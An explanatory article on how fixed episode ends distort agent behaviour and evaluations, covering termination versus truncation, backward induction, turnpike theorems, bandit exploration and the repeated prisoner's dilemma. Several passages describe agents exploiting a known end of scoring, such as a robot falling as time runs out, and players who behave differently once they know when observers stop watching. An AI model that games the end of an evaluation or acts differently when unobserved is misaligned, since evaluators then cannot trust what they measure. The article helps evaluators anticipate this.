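# How Finite Episodes Distort Agent Behaviour Near the End

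## What can end in an episode, and why it matters

In computer science, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts in an environment and responds to what it finds there, such as a chess engine or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Developers usually test agents in episodes. An episode is one run through a task, and it often ends after a fixed number of steps, rounds, simulated days or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Many of the same agents then go into open-ended deployment, with no end date fixed in advance.

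The stop can mislead a tester in two ways. An end effect is a change in the agent's behaviour because the end is near, or because the agent believes it is. A cutoff artefact is a measurement error that arises because the record stops too early, for instance before the consequences of an action have arrived. It can occur whether or not the agent changed its behaviour.

People often show end effects. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, collect examples from research on humans: patients raise their worries as the appointment is closing, negotiators concede shortly before a deadline, and bidders wait until the last seconds of an auction. A typical cutoff artefact occurs in a medical trial that follows its patients for one year. A drug that causes harm in the third year will appear safe, even though nobody in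 the trial behaved differently as it ended.

### Rewards and returns

The precise terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (its present situation) and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and the agent aims to make it as large as possible on average.

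Distant rewards usually count for less than near ones. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives *k* steps from now has the weight γ to the power *k* − 1. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set two versions of the return side by side. Without any end, the return after step *t* is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

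With a horizon *T*, the number of steps over which the score runs, it is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The endless sum needs a γ below 1 to stay finite. The sum with a horizon is always finite, so γ can be 1, which makes every step count equally. Otherwise the two formulas match term by term up to the reward at step *T*, where the sum with a horizon ends. That sum leaves out a penalty that comes even one step later, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to avoid the penalty.

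A finite horizon changes the return more as the episode nears its end. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the horizon is 1,000 steps. At the start, the discounted return is about 100 with or without the horizon. With one step left, it is 1 with the horizon and still 100 without it.

### The Last Moment task

Pardo and colleagues use a task with two states, A and B, to show how a known end affects the best policy. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode stops after *T* steps.

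With γ = 1, an agent that jumps in step *k* gets a reward of 1 and then −1 for each of the *T* − *k* steps that remain, so its total is 1 − (*T* − *k*). Jumping in the last step gives 1. Jumping one step earlier gives 0, which is no better than never jumping, and jumping any earlier gives a negative total. The best policy is therefore to wait for *T* − 1 steps and then jump.

If the run continues for *m* steps after the agent expected it to stop, the total becomes 1 − *m*. One extra step cancels the gain, and a hundred extra steps turn it into a loss of 99.

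If the run never ends, the value of jumping, counted from the moment of the jump, is 1 − γ − γ² − …, which equals 1 − γ/(1 − γ). This is negative for any γ above one half (for γ = 0.99 it is −98), so an agent with such a γ should stay in A forever. The best policy for a run that ends differs only on the last step, when the agent should jump instead of staying.

The agent also needs to know which step it is in. State A looks the same in step 1 as in step *T*, so without that information the agent cannot identify the last step. In episodes of three or more steps, the best it can then do is stay put and earn nothing.

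This is a toy example, built to make the trap as stark as possible, but the pattern also appears in richer tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a time limit, and it learned to throw itself forward and fall just as its time ran out.

### Four things that can end

In the Last Moment task, the scored period ends. In a real test, the agent's lookahead, its resources and the evaluator's record can also run out, possibly at different times.

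Sales bonuses are a familiar example of a scored period. A salesperson whose bonus depends on the quarter's sales offers steep discounts on the last day of March, and the firm pays for them in April. This end effect depends on when the salesperson believes the quarter ends, so someone who has the date wrong will discount on the wrong day.

Lookahead is how many steps ahead the agent plans. A hiker who can see only as far as the next bend might pick the path that looks flattest up to that point, without accounting for a steep climb just beyond it, even with hours left to walk. The resulting behaviour looks like an end effect, and chess programmers know a version of it as the horizon effect. But it can appear anywhere in a run, and moving the end of the episode will not remove it.

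A resource is anything the agent uses up, and a budget caps how much of it the agent can use. Someone who sees that their phone is at five per cent dims the screen and stops taking photographs, which is an end effect. If the battery gauge is broken, they carry on as normal and the phone dies halfway through a message. Anyone who receives half the message and judges the sender by it is misled by a cutoff artefact. The same budget can produce either distortion, depending largely on whether the agent can see how much is left.

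The evaluator's record ends when the evaluator stops watching. A television viewer who switches off a football match in the eightieth minute and reports the score may well be wrong, even though the players have done nothing differently. The error is purely a cutoff artefact as long as the players do not know when the record ends. If they learn that the club's scouts always leave after eighty minutes, the end of the record becomes the end of a scored period for them, and some will play accordingly.

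Tests of language-model agents easily produce cutoff artefacts, because nearly every test has a cap. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets an evaluator limit a run's time, messages, turns, tokens or cost, since agents get stuck and commands sometimes hang. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, the software still scores a run that hits a limit, using whatever output exists by then, and the mark is nearly always "incorrect". An agent one command away from the answer therefore gets the same mark as one that had been stuck for an hour.

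*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a record of this kind can fall short of what the agent did. Its agents move through simulated houses, see only a first-person camera image, and must end each episode by reporting the state of the task. One score measures whether the house reached the required state, and a second measures whether the agent also reported it correctly. If the agent runs out of steps before reporting, its second score is zero whatever it has achieved. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought about the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% when the report was also required. On the simplest tasks, which only require the agent to click on an object in plain view, InternVL3.5-38B did what was required in 79.2% of episodes but got credit in only 16.0%.

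Someone who saw only the 16.0% would wrongly conclude that the model can rarely find the object. But the step limit explains only part of the gap. InternVL3.5-38B often uses up its steps without ever reporting, and failing to notice that a job is finished is a real fault in an agent. A larger budget would close the gap only in episodes where the model would have reported later.

### Termination and truncation

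In reinforcement learning, an episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination is part of the task, and no further reward exists after it. Truncation is imposed from outside and stops a task that would otherwise have continued. Gymnasium, a widely used software library of practice environments for agents, reports the two separately.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain the difference with a motor race over a set number of laps. If the race terminates at the finishing line, the agent can take the last bend so fast that the car would crash just beyond it, because the episode ends before the crash can reduce its reward. If the line is only where the simulation happened to stop, the agent should drive as though more laps were coming. It will then be somewhat slower over the laps that count, but safer towards the end.

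Whether an episode's end is a termination or a truncation depends on whether the task could yield more reward afterwards, so a time limit can be either. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, counts a time limit as termination if it is built into the task. A robot straying out of bounds may count as truncation if the boundary is only a physical restriction of the set-up and not part of the task. The post is more careful than Towers and colleagues, who describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time, which could suggest that every time limit is a truncation.

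The same post sorts tasks by how they end. Finite-horizon tasks, such as a ten-round game, stop after a fixed number of steps. Indefinite-horizon tasks, such as finding the way out of a maze, must end at some point, but nobody knows in advance when. Continuing tasks, such as keeping a building at the right temperature, have no end, so any test must truncate them.

The distinction changes what an end effect means to an evaluator. An agent that spends everything in the final round of a ten-round game is playing correctly, and its behaviour misleads only someone predicting what it would do in a game without a final round. An agent that does the same when a continuing task is cut short has treated a truncation as a termination. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* assumes that this cannot come from foresight, since in an endless task the agent "has no idea about this time-limit". That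 is true of many simple environments, but it is a much less safe assumption about an agent that can read its instructions, remember earlier steps or stop the run itself.

### Knowing the end, inferring it, bringing it about

An end that the agent neither knows of nor suspects cannot cause an end effect, though it can still cause a cutoff artefact. An evaluator therefore needs to find out what evidence the agent has about the end, which is sometimes more than expected and sometimes less.

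Announcing a deadline may have little effect unless agents are also told how much time remains. Sehgal and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation deducted time for each message at the pace of ordinary speech. Agents told only the total time at the start closed 12 deals in 300 negotiations, while those also told the seconds left with each message closed 97. The offers were worth almost the same in both conditions, but agents accepted them more readily when they were told the time left.

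When the researchers limited the number of turns instead of the seconds, between 98% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the agents could evidently bargain. Turns are also easier to track, because the agents could see the whole conversation so far but had no clock and would have had to estimate seconds from the length of the messages. Sehgal and colleagues say that this comparison alone cannot show whether the agents lost track of the time or merely failed to act on it. In a follow-up, repeating the original total at every turn did not reliably have the same benefit as giving the time left.

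An agent may learn a time limit even if nobody tells it. For example, an agent trained on thousands of 300-step episodes could learn that they end after 300 steps. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, an agent only needs to know how much time has elapsed, which it can measure from the start of the episode. In a running task, it could also estimate the elapsed time roughly from the distance covered.

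Some agents can also end the run themselves, so its length depends partly on their behaviour. If the Last Moment task is given a "quit" action, the agent no longer needs to know *T*, because the best policy is now to jump in the first step, collect 1, and quit before the first penalty.

*Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports who or what ended each episode for three agents on simulated robot tasks. Each agent had 900 episodes, and each episode was limited to 150 decisions and a fixed amount of simulated time.

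| How the episode ended | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gemini-4-Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 460 | 385 | 829 |
| Decisions ran out | 29 | 286 | 0 |
| Simulated time ran out | 75 | 94 | 6 |
| The environment recorded completion | 336 | 134 | 65 |
| The researchers decided by hand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single success rate for each agent would hide whether it failed by stopping early or by being cut off. Gemini-4-Argon used about 33 decisions per episode on average and succeeded in only 42 episodes, so it mostly stopped early with the task undone. A higher limit would probably not change its low score. But limits cut off 380 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 900 episodes, and the scores alone don't show how many of those it would have completed.

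In all these cases, an evaluator wants to know which part of the observed behaviour would remain if the run did not stop. Counting the steps that look normal is a poor way to find out. In a ten-step Last Moment task, the agent's first nine actions are exactly what it should do in an endless run. Its entire score comes from the tenth, the only action that would not remain if the run continued.

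## Working out how the best behaviour changes as time runs out

An evaluator who can write down a task's rewards can often predict the end effect before running any test. The method, called backward induction, finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. This gives the behaviour of a perfect planner, which is a baseline for judging real agents. The method assumes that the agent acts alone. When several agents plan based on what they expect the others to do, an effect in the last round can spread back through the whole game.

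### The finite-horizon recursion

Let $V_n(s)$ be the largest total reward that an agent in state *s* can expect when it has *n* steps left, counting the present one. Then

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\, V_{n-1}(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance outcomes. The calculation starts from the terminal value $V_0(s)$, the worth assigned to ending the run in state $s$. In a test that ignores everything after the last step, $V_0$ is zero for every state.

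The best action depends on *n* because $V_{n-1}$ is a different function for each *n*. Two agents in the same state with the same choices may have different best actions if one has three steps left and the other has three hundred.

In the Last Moment task, for example, $V_1(A) = 1$ because the agent can jump in the last step. With more steps left, the agent can still get that 1 by staying in A and jumping later, while jumping now earns less, so the best action changes only at *n* = 1.

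### An investment that stops paying

Suppose an agent earns an income of *y* each step. Once per step, it can spend 4 to raise its income by 1 in every later step. Nothing counts after the end, so the value with no steps left is $V_0 = 0$.

With *n* steps left, an investment brings in 1 in each of the *n* − 1 steps that follow. Subtracting the initial 4 leaves a net gain of *n* − 5. With six steps left the agent gains 1, with five it breaks even, and in the last step it loses 4. Investing produces a net gain only if at least five steps follow, so the agent does not invest in the last five steps.

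In a ten-step run, the best plan is to invest in the first five steps and then stop. This earns 15 more than never investing, and an agent that kept investing to the end would lose 10 of that 15. In a 500-step run, the best plan is to invest for 495 steps and then stop. The end effect lasts five steps in both runs, which is 50% of the short run and 1% of the long one. An evaluator who watched only the short run might report that the agent invests about half the time, when it would invest 99% of the time in the 500-step run.

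If the run never ends, the agent needs a discount factor γ below 1, and an investment is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds the cost of 4 whenever γ is above 0.8. An agent with such a γ should invest at every step forever, and one with a lower γ should never invest.

Adding a discount factor to a run that ends can make the end effect last longer. At γ = 0.9, the agent doesn't invest in the last six steps. At γ = 0.81, investing is barely worthwhile even without an end, so the end can change the decision from further back, and the agent doesn't invest in the last fourteen steps.

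The best behaviour also depends on the terminal value. If the agent scored an extra 5 for each unit of income it had at the end, it should invest even in the last step, and the end effect would vanish.

### How far back the end can reach

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, sets out the classical theorem for tasks with a finite number of states and actions and a γ below 1. Under these conditions, there is a number *K* such that, with more than *K* steps left, every best action is also a best action in the endless task. The smallest such number is called the "turnpike integer". It depends on the task and the terminal value but not on the length of the run, so a longer run adds only steps that the end does not affect.

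The proof also provides a way to estimate *K*. Let Δ be the smallest amount that an agent loses, in the endless task, by taking a wrong action once and acting perfectly afterwards. Let *D* be the largest error in the terminal value, meaning the gap between $V_0$ and what each state would be worth if the task went on forever. Each step of backward induction shrinks that error by at least the factor γ, so after *k* steps it is at most $\gamma^k D$. Once the error is below Δ/2, it is too small to make a wrong action look best. It is therefore enough that

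$$k > \frac{\ln(2D/\Delta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

In a task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $V_0 = 0$, no state can be worth more than 10 at γ = 0.9, so *D* is at most 10. If Δ is 0.1, the end can affect at most the last 51 steps. At γ = 0.99, *D* can be as large as 100 and the limit rises to 757 steps. The true number may be far smaller in both cases.

Piunovskiy also cautions that when two actions are equally good in the endless task, the end of a finite episode can determine which is better, however far away it is. The choice then makes little difference to the agent's total reward, but an evaluator who counts actions could still see a difference between short and long runs.

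### The turnpike property

Economists found a similar pattern in plans for a nation's growth. Frank Ramsey described an early case in 1928, and John von Neumann described another in 1938. In 1958, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the pattern after the turnpike, an American toll road. A driver on a short trip may do best to stay on minor roads, but on a long trip it is better to detour to the turnpike, drive most of the distance on it, and leave it near the destination. In their work, the turnpike was the fastest steady growth of an economy's capital, and a planner with enough time should approach it whatever mix of capital they start with or want at the end.

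Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, define the property precisely. Choose any tolerance ε. The best plan then spends only a limited number of steps further than ε from a particular steady state, and that limit depends on neither the starting point nor the length of the run, *T*. This definition does not fix when those steps occur. A stronger version, the exponential turnpike, places them at the two ends:

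$$\|x_t - \bar{x}\| \le C\left(\rho^{\,t} + \rho^{\,T-t}\right)$$

The left side is the distance at time *t* between the state $x_t$ and the steady state $\bar{x}$. On the right, the constants *C* and ρ don't depend on *T*, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The term $\rho^t$ shrinks as the agent gets further from the start, and $\rho^{T-t}$ grows as it nears the end. With *C* = 5, ρ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent could be off the turnpike for up to 44 steps at each end. A run of 1,000 steps would then have a middle of more than 900 steps, while a run of 80 might have none.

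Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the three phases with a fishery. Without fishing, the density of fish settles at 5. The fleet can fish at any rate from 0 to 5, and its score rises with the catch and falls with the effort. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25, which removes fish as fast as they multiply. If the density starts below 2.75, the fleet should not fish until it rises to that level. If it starts above 2.75, the fleet should fish at the full rate until it falls to that level. In either case, the fleet should then hold the rate at 2.25.

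Shortly before the end, the fleet should switch to the full rate of 5, because it gets no credit for fish left in the water. An agent running a business may likewise run it down before a scoring date. With these numbers, the final burst lasts about 0.23 units of time, and the density falls from 2.75 to about 1.7. The burst is the same length in any season long enough for the fleet to reach the steady state first.

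The end can also have the opposite effect on the fleet. In a variant of the fishery, Faulwasser and Grüne add a large bonus for fish left at the end, and the best plan then gives up some of its running score to build up the stock. In another, they require a final density of 3 although the best steady density is 3.64, so the fleet has to leave the steady state. The final phase disappears only if the fleet can end at the steady state and an extra fish is worth as much at the end as in mid-season.

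### When the turnpike exists

The turnpike property requires two main conditions. First, the agent must be able to reach the steady state, or get arbitrarily close to it, from wherever it starts. Second, the agent must lose at least a fixed amount α for every step it spends further than ε from that state, apart from a limited one-off gain *B* that it can make by using up what it has.

An agent could always travel to the steady state and stay there, losing only *L* on the way, so the best plan loses at most *L*. A plan that spends *K* steps away from the steady state loses at least *K*α − *B*, so for the best plan *K* is at most (*L* + *B*)/α, however long the run is.

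Both conditions are hard to check in a realistic task. In *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, Trélat and Zuazua (2025) prove the exponential version for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided that the controller can steer the system to any state. For most other systems, their result holds only near a given steady state. A task with two equally good steady states may have two turnpikes, and the agent's starting point can then determine which one it takes. An evaluator who always starts the agent in the same place would see only one.

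Randomness is a smaller complication. *Turnpike and dissipativity in generalized discrete-time stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* (Schießl, Ou and Faulwasser, 2023) shows that in a random system, a stationary process takes the place of the steady state. The state keeps fluctuating in the middle of the run, but the statistical pattern of its fluctuations stays the same. The agent's individual actions may never settle down, so an evaluator should look for stable averages and spreads.

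The property fails in some simple tasks. Suppose a robot moves one metre per step. Its score is the furthest distance in metres that it reaches from its charger, but it scores nothing unless it is back by the end. It should turn round halfway through the run. The return takes half the run, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000, because no state is worth staying in.

Piunovskiy gives a less obvious case. An agent starts at a whole-number height and moves down until it drops below zero, so the remaining height represents the remaining time. Its safe move earns 2 and takes it down two units. Its gamble earns slightly more but sometimes takes it down three units. For example, the gamble could earn 2.25 and be equally likely to take the agent down two or three units, which fits Piunovskiy's conditions. The safe move then earns 1 per unit of height and the gamble only 0.9, so always playing safe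 seems best for an agent with far to go.

The agent should gamble at every odd height above 1, however far it is from the end. If it made only two-unit moves from an odd height, it would finish with one spare unit that earns nothing. The gamble collects an extra 0.25 each time, and the first three-unit drop uses up only the spare unit. After that drop, the agent is at an even height and should play safe until its last move. No run is long enough to remove this end effect, because two-unit moves never change an odd height into an even one. Piunovskiy's conditions imply that the turnpike would return if both moves sometimes covered two units and sometimes three.

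When the property holds, engineers use it in receding-horizon control. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again.

### Exploration loses its value

Trying something unfamiliar may also earn an agent less reward now, and what it learns is useful only if it has choices left to make. Researchers study this trade-off with bandits, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose average payouts it does not know.

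Suppose one machine always pays 0.5. A new machine pays 1 every time with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays nothing, and a single try shows which. The try loses 0.4 on average, because the agent gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.1. It adds 0.05 on average to each later play, because there is a one-in-ten chance of gaining an extra 0.5. Trying the new machine is therefore worthwhile only if more than eight plays follow. In a test of nine plays, the agent gains nothing on average by trying it, while in a test of ten it should try it on the first play.

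This end effect is easy to miss because it shows up at the start of the run. An agent should do any exploring early, while it can still use what it learns. An evaluator who watched the nine-play test would see the agent choose the familiar machine every time, with no change in behaviour near the end.

The exact calculation soon becomes very large when there are several uncertain machines. A common shortcut is to give each machine an index, equal to its estimated payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, and play the machine with the highest index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies an index that depends on the number of rounds left. This index can be understood as the highest price per round that a rational player would pay to use the machine, if they could stop at any time before the end.

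Lattimore proves limits on the bonus when payouts follow a bell curve. With 10,000 rounds left, the bonus is at most about 3.4 times the standard deviation of the player's uncertainty about a machine. This limit falls to about 2.2 with 100 rounds left and about 1.5 with 10 left. In the last round the bonus is zero, and the player should choose the machine with the best estimate. The value of exploring therefore falls slowly for most of a long run, then drops quickly near the end.

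Some good agents don't follow this pattern. A widely used rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus doesn't depend on when the run will stop. It keeps growing for a machine that goes unplayed, even just before the end. An agent using UCB would have no end effect, though it would waste some of its last plays on exploration.

### What people and language models do

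*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson et al., 2014) used the "Horizon Task" to test whether people explore more when they have more choices left. In the study, 31 students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each payout was between 1 and 100 points and varied around the machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. One machine's average was always 4 to 30 points higher than the other's.

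Every game opened with four plays in which the computer told the student which machine to use. In some games the student played each machine twice, and in others one machine three times and the other once. The student then had either one free choice or six, and the screen showed how many. The researchers compared the first free choice in the two lengths of game. At that point students had the same kind of information in both, and only the number of remaining choices differed.

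With six choices ahead, students leaned towards the machine they had seen less often, choosing it half the time even when its payout so far was 8 points lower than the other's. Their choices also followed the observed payouts less closely. Psychologists call the first change directed exploration (seeking out information) and the second random exploration (choosing less consistently). In the longer games, 25 of the 30 students in the analysis sought more information and 28 chose more randomly.

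Backward induction predicts the direction of the first change but not its size, because the students valued information more than a perfect planner would. It does not predict the second change, because a perfect planner in this task never chooses at random.

The effect also appears in a much larger dataset. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled results from 1,392 players of the Horizon Task and trained neural networks to predict their choices. On average, the networks correctly predicted 81.1% of first free choices in the one-choice games and 73.1% in the six-choice games. A similar gap appeared in each player's first game, so practice cannot fully explain it.

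In the six-choice games, players generally became more predictable as their choices ran out. But even their last choice was harder to predict than the only choice in a short game, although no choices followed either one. The comparison is imperfect because players of the longer game had seen more payouts by then. Still, an evaluator should not assume that an agent behaves the same way at the end of a long run as in a short one.

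*CogBench* (2024) includes the Horizon Task in a set of psychology experiments for testing language models, and scores the first free choice. If the model has seen both machines equally often, choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. If it has seen one less often, choosing that one counts as directed exploration. The one-choice games are the baseline, because exploring in them can bring no later benefit.

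That baseline is essential. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3 did as well as people in the one-choice games. But an agent that never looks ahead could also match people in those games, so the result doesn't show how GPT-3 responds to a longer future.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. Given a person's earlier choices, Centaur predicted the next one about as well as a model designed for such tasks. When Centaur played by itself, the effect of the horizon disappeared, and it did not shift from exploring to exploiting as people do. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current agents. But an agent that can predict how people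 respond to an approaching end may not respond that way itself, so an evaluator has to let it act.

Many language models explore too little whether or not time is short. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a common tendency to stick with whatever has paid off so far. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a general goal often settled early on a poor machine, which suggests that they did not work out for themselves that they needed to explore. A model like this may behave identically in short and long tests. The short test would still not be a good guide to sound long-run behaviour, because even in the long test the model would be acting as a perfect planner acts only when time is short.

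### Estimating how many final steps to distrust

An evaluator can turn all this into a rough estimate before the first run.

1. List the actions whose costs and benefits come at different times, such as maintenance, training, saving and trying new methods. Include shortcuts that store up trouble for later, since taking one amounts to refusing an investment.
2. For each action, estimate its cost *c*, its benefit per step *g*, and the delay *d* before the benefit starts. Without discounting, the action pays only if more than *d* + *c*/*g* steps follow.
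3. If one action is useful only after another, treat them as a single project and count the time for both. A new road may pay for itself only once someone has built a factory beside it.
4. Take the longest payback time on the list as the number of final steps to distrust. Repeat the sum with less favourable guesses, because a small change in a close decision can lengthen the end effect considerably.
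5. If the task is simple enough to model, run the recursion twice, once with a very low terminal value and once with a very high one. Count back from the end until both runs recommend the same actions and continue to do so. If they never settle on the same actions, treat no part of the record as free of the end's influence.

An agent manages a simulated shop for 60 days. Training an employee costs 300 and brings in an extra 20 a day after a delay of five days. The training makes a profit only if more than 5 + 300/20 = 20 days follow, so a perfect planner would train nobody in the last 21 days. If no other investment takes longer to pay off, the evaluator should distrust those 21 days as evidence of how the agent invests. They make up 35% of the 60-day test, but would be about 6% of a year-long one. In a test of 21 days or fewer, a perfect planner would never train anyone, so the evaluator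 would see no change in behaviour to warn them of the problem.

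## Predicting play between agents who know the last round

In the simulated shop, the end of the test affects only the final days, when training no longer has time to pay for itself. If the return on an investment depends on another player who also knows which round is the last, the effect can spread back to the first round.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

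Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate. A player who cooperates gives up points now but may persuade the partner to cooperate later. Whether the player recovers those points depends on what the partner does.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. In round 9, the only reason to cooperate would be to get the partner to cooperate in round 10. But the partner will defect in round 10 anyway, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round, so each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Players would also defect in every round of a 1,000-round game if they knew its length.

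The end effect spreads to earlier rounds because the partner also looks ahead. Against a partner who cooperates until somebody defects, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points and limits the end effect to one round. If both players adopt that plan, each gets only 28, and either could get 30 by starting to defect in round 9. Each time, the player who starts defecting one round earlier gains 2 points, but once the partner does the same, both are 2 points worse off than before. After ten such steps, both defect from the start.

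### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten devised a game in which the same reasoning seems much harder to accept. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

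In the last town, a price war would lose the chain 2 points with no later competitor to deter, so the chain shares and the competitor enters. The competitor in town 19 can work this out. A price war there could not keep the last competitor away, so the chain would share in town 19 as well. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters, the chain always shares, and it earns 40 points in total.

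Most people would advise the chain to fight. Suppose it starts a price war against anyone who enters in the first 17 towns and shares the market in the last three. If this deters all 17 competitors, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter and face price wars, it earns 41.

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (a 1974 working paper, published in a journal in 1978), Selten found no flaw in the logic of the induction. To him, the paradox was that sensible, well-informed people would still not follow it. He explained this by proposing that people make decisions at several levels, from routine to careful reasoning, and can understand the rational solution without acting on it.

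### Why players might cooperate under a known end

Other theorists looked for reasons why even a careful reasoner might cooperate. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about the partner can be enough.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a small chance δ that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Ana's previous move. In fact, Ben only wants points. If he defects just after Ana has cooperated, she learns that he is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect from then on. Ben would gain at most one good round and lose all later cooperation. When many rounds remain, that loss is larger than the gain, so he imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near. Ana can then cooperate for most of the game, even if she is almost certain that he is pretending.

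Kreps and colleagues also put a limit on the end effect. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Let *a* be the payoff to a lone defector and *b* the payoff to a lone cooperator. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players, nobody defects while the number of rounds left is more than

$$1 + \frac{2a - 4b + 2\delta}{\delta}$$

Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5. If δ is 10%, defection can occur only in the last 63 rounds, however long the game is. Players therefore cooperate for at least 937 rounds in a game of 1,000, but the limit guarantees no cooperation in a game of ten. The period of defection may be far shorter than 63 rounds, and Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which players should defect only in the last round.

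The doubt can be very slight. Ana may even know that Ben is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as Ben isn't sure that she knows. He keeps cooperating in case she believes he is one, and she cooperates because she benefits too. An evaluator who watches only the early rounds of a long game therefore cannot tell Ben from a real tit-for-tat player, because both make the same moves until near the end.

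The economist Roy Radner proposed a simpler explanation, in which players are content with a plan that is nearly the best. Against a partner who cooperates until somebody defects, defecting in round 10 raises a player's total from 30 to 32. Someone who doesn't care about 2 points in 30 has no reason to defect, and in a game of 1,000 rounds the gain is only 2 points in 3,000. This explanation works if players weigh the gain against the whole game. A player who reconsiders in the last round compares 5 points with 3, which is a harder difference to ignore.

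Experiments with very short rounds fit this explanation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let people change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, with points building up continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When the game was divided into eight rounds, people cooperated less than half as much, and with a single choice they hardly cooperated at all. With one-second rounds, they cooperated almost as much as in the continuous game. Defecting first gains very little if the partner can respond within a second.

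Limited memory can have a similar effect, as the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in 1985. If each player is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, the rule "cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect" needs only two states. A plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth needs ten, because the machine has to count the rounds. A machine with nine states can delay its first defection only until round 9. Against a partner using the two-state rule, that earns 30 points, no more than cooperating throughout. This explanation no longer applies if the game displays the round number, because the player doesn't have to count.

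All of these explanations are needed because a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In 1985, the economists Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna studied repeated games in which a single round has several equilibria. In those games, players can sometimes sustain cooperation in earlier rounds even though they know which round is the last.

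Suppose each player can also quit for a round. If both quit, each loses 2 points, and if only one quits, each loses 3. Mutual quitting is then an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, because a player who expects the partner to quit does best to quit as well. The players can agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect together in the tenth, and to quit in every remaining round if anyone defects early. A player who defected in round 9 would gain 2 points immediately but lose 3 in the last round, which would be worth −2 instead of 1. The threat is believable because mutual quitting is an equilibrium, so the end effect is limited to the last round.

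### Situations that rational players never reach

Critics of backward induction object that it depends on what rational players would do in situations they would never reach. Predicting play in round 9 requires knowing what the players would do in round 10, even if they had cooperated until then. But players who are rational in the required sense defect from the start, so they would never reach round 10 with a history of cooperation. A player who did would have good reason to doubt that the partner reasons by induction. In the chain-store game, backward induction requires the seventeenth competitor to believe that the chain will share the market, even after watching it start sixteen price wars.

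Defenders of the argument can reply that each departure from the rational plan is an isolated slip, and so is no evidence of what the player will do next. This makes the argument consistent, but it is hard to believe that sixteen departures in a row are all isolated slips.

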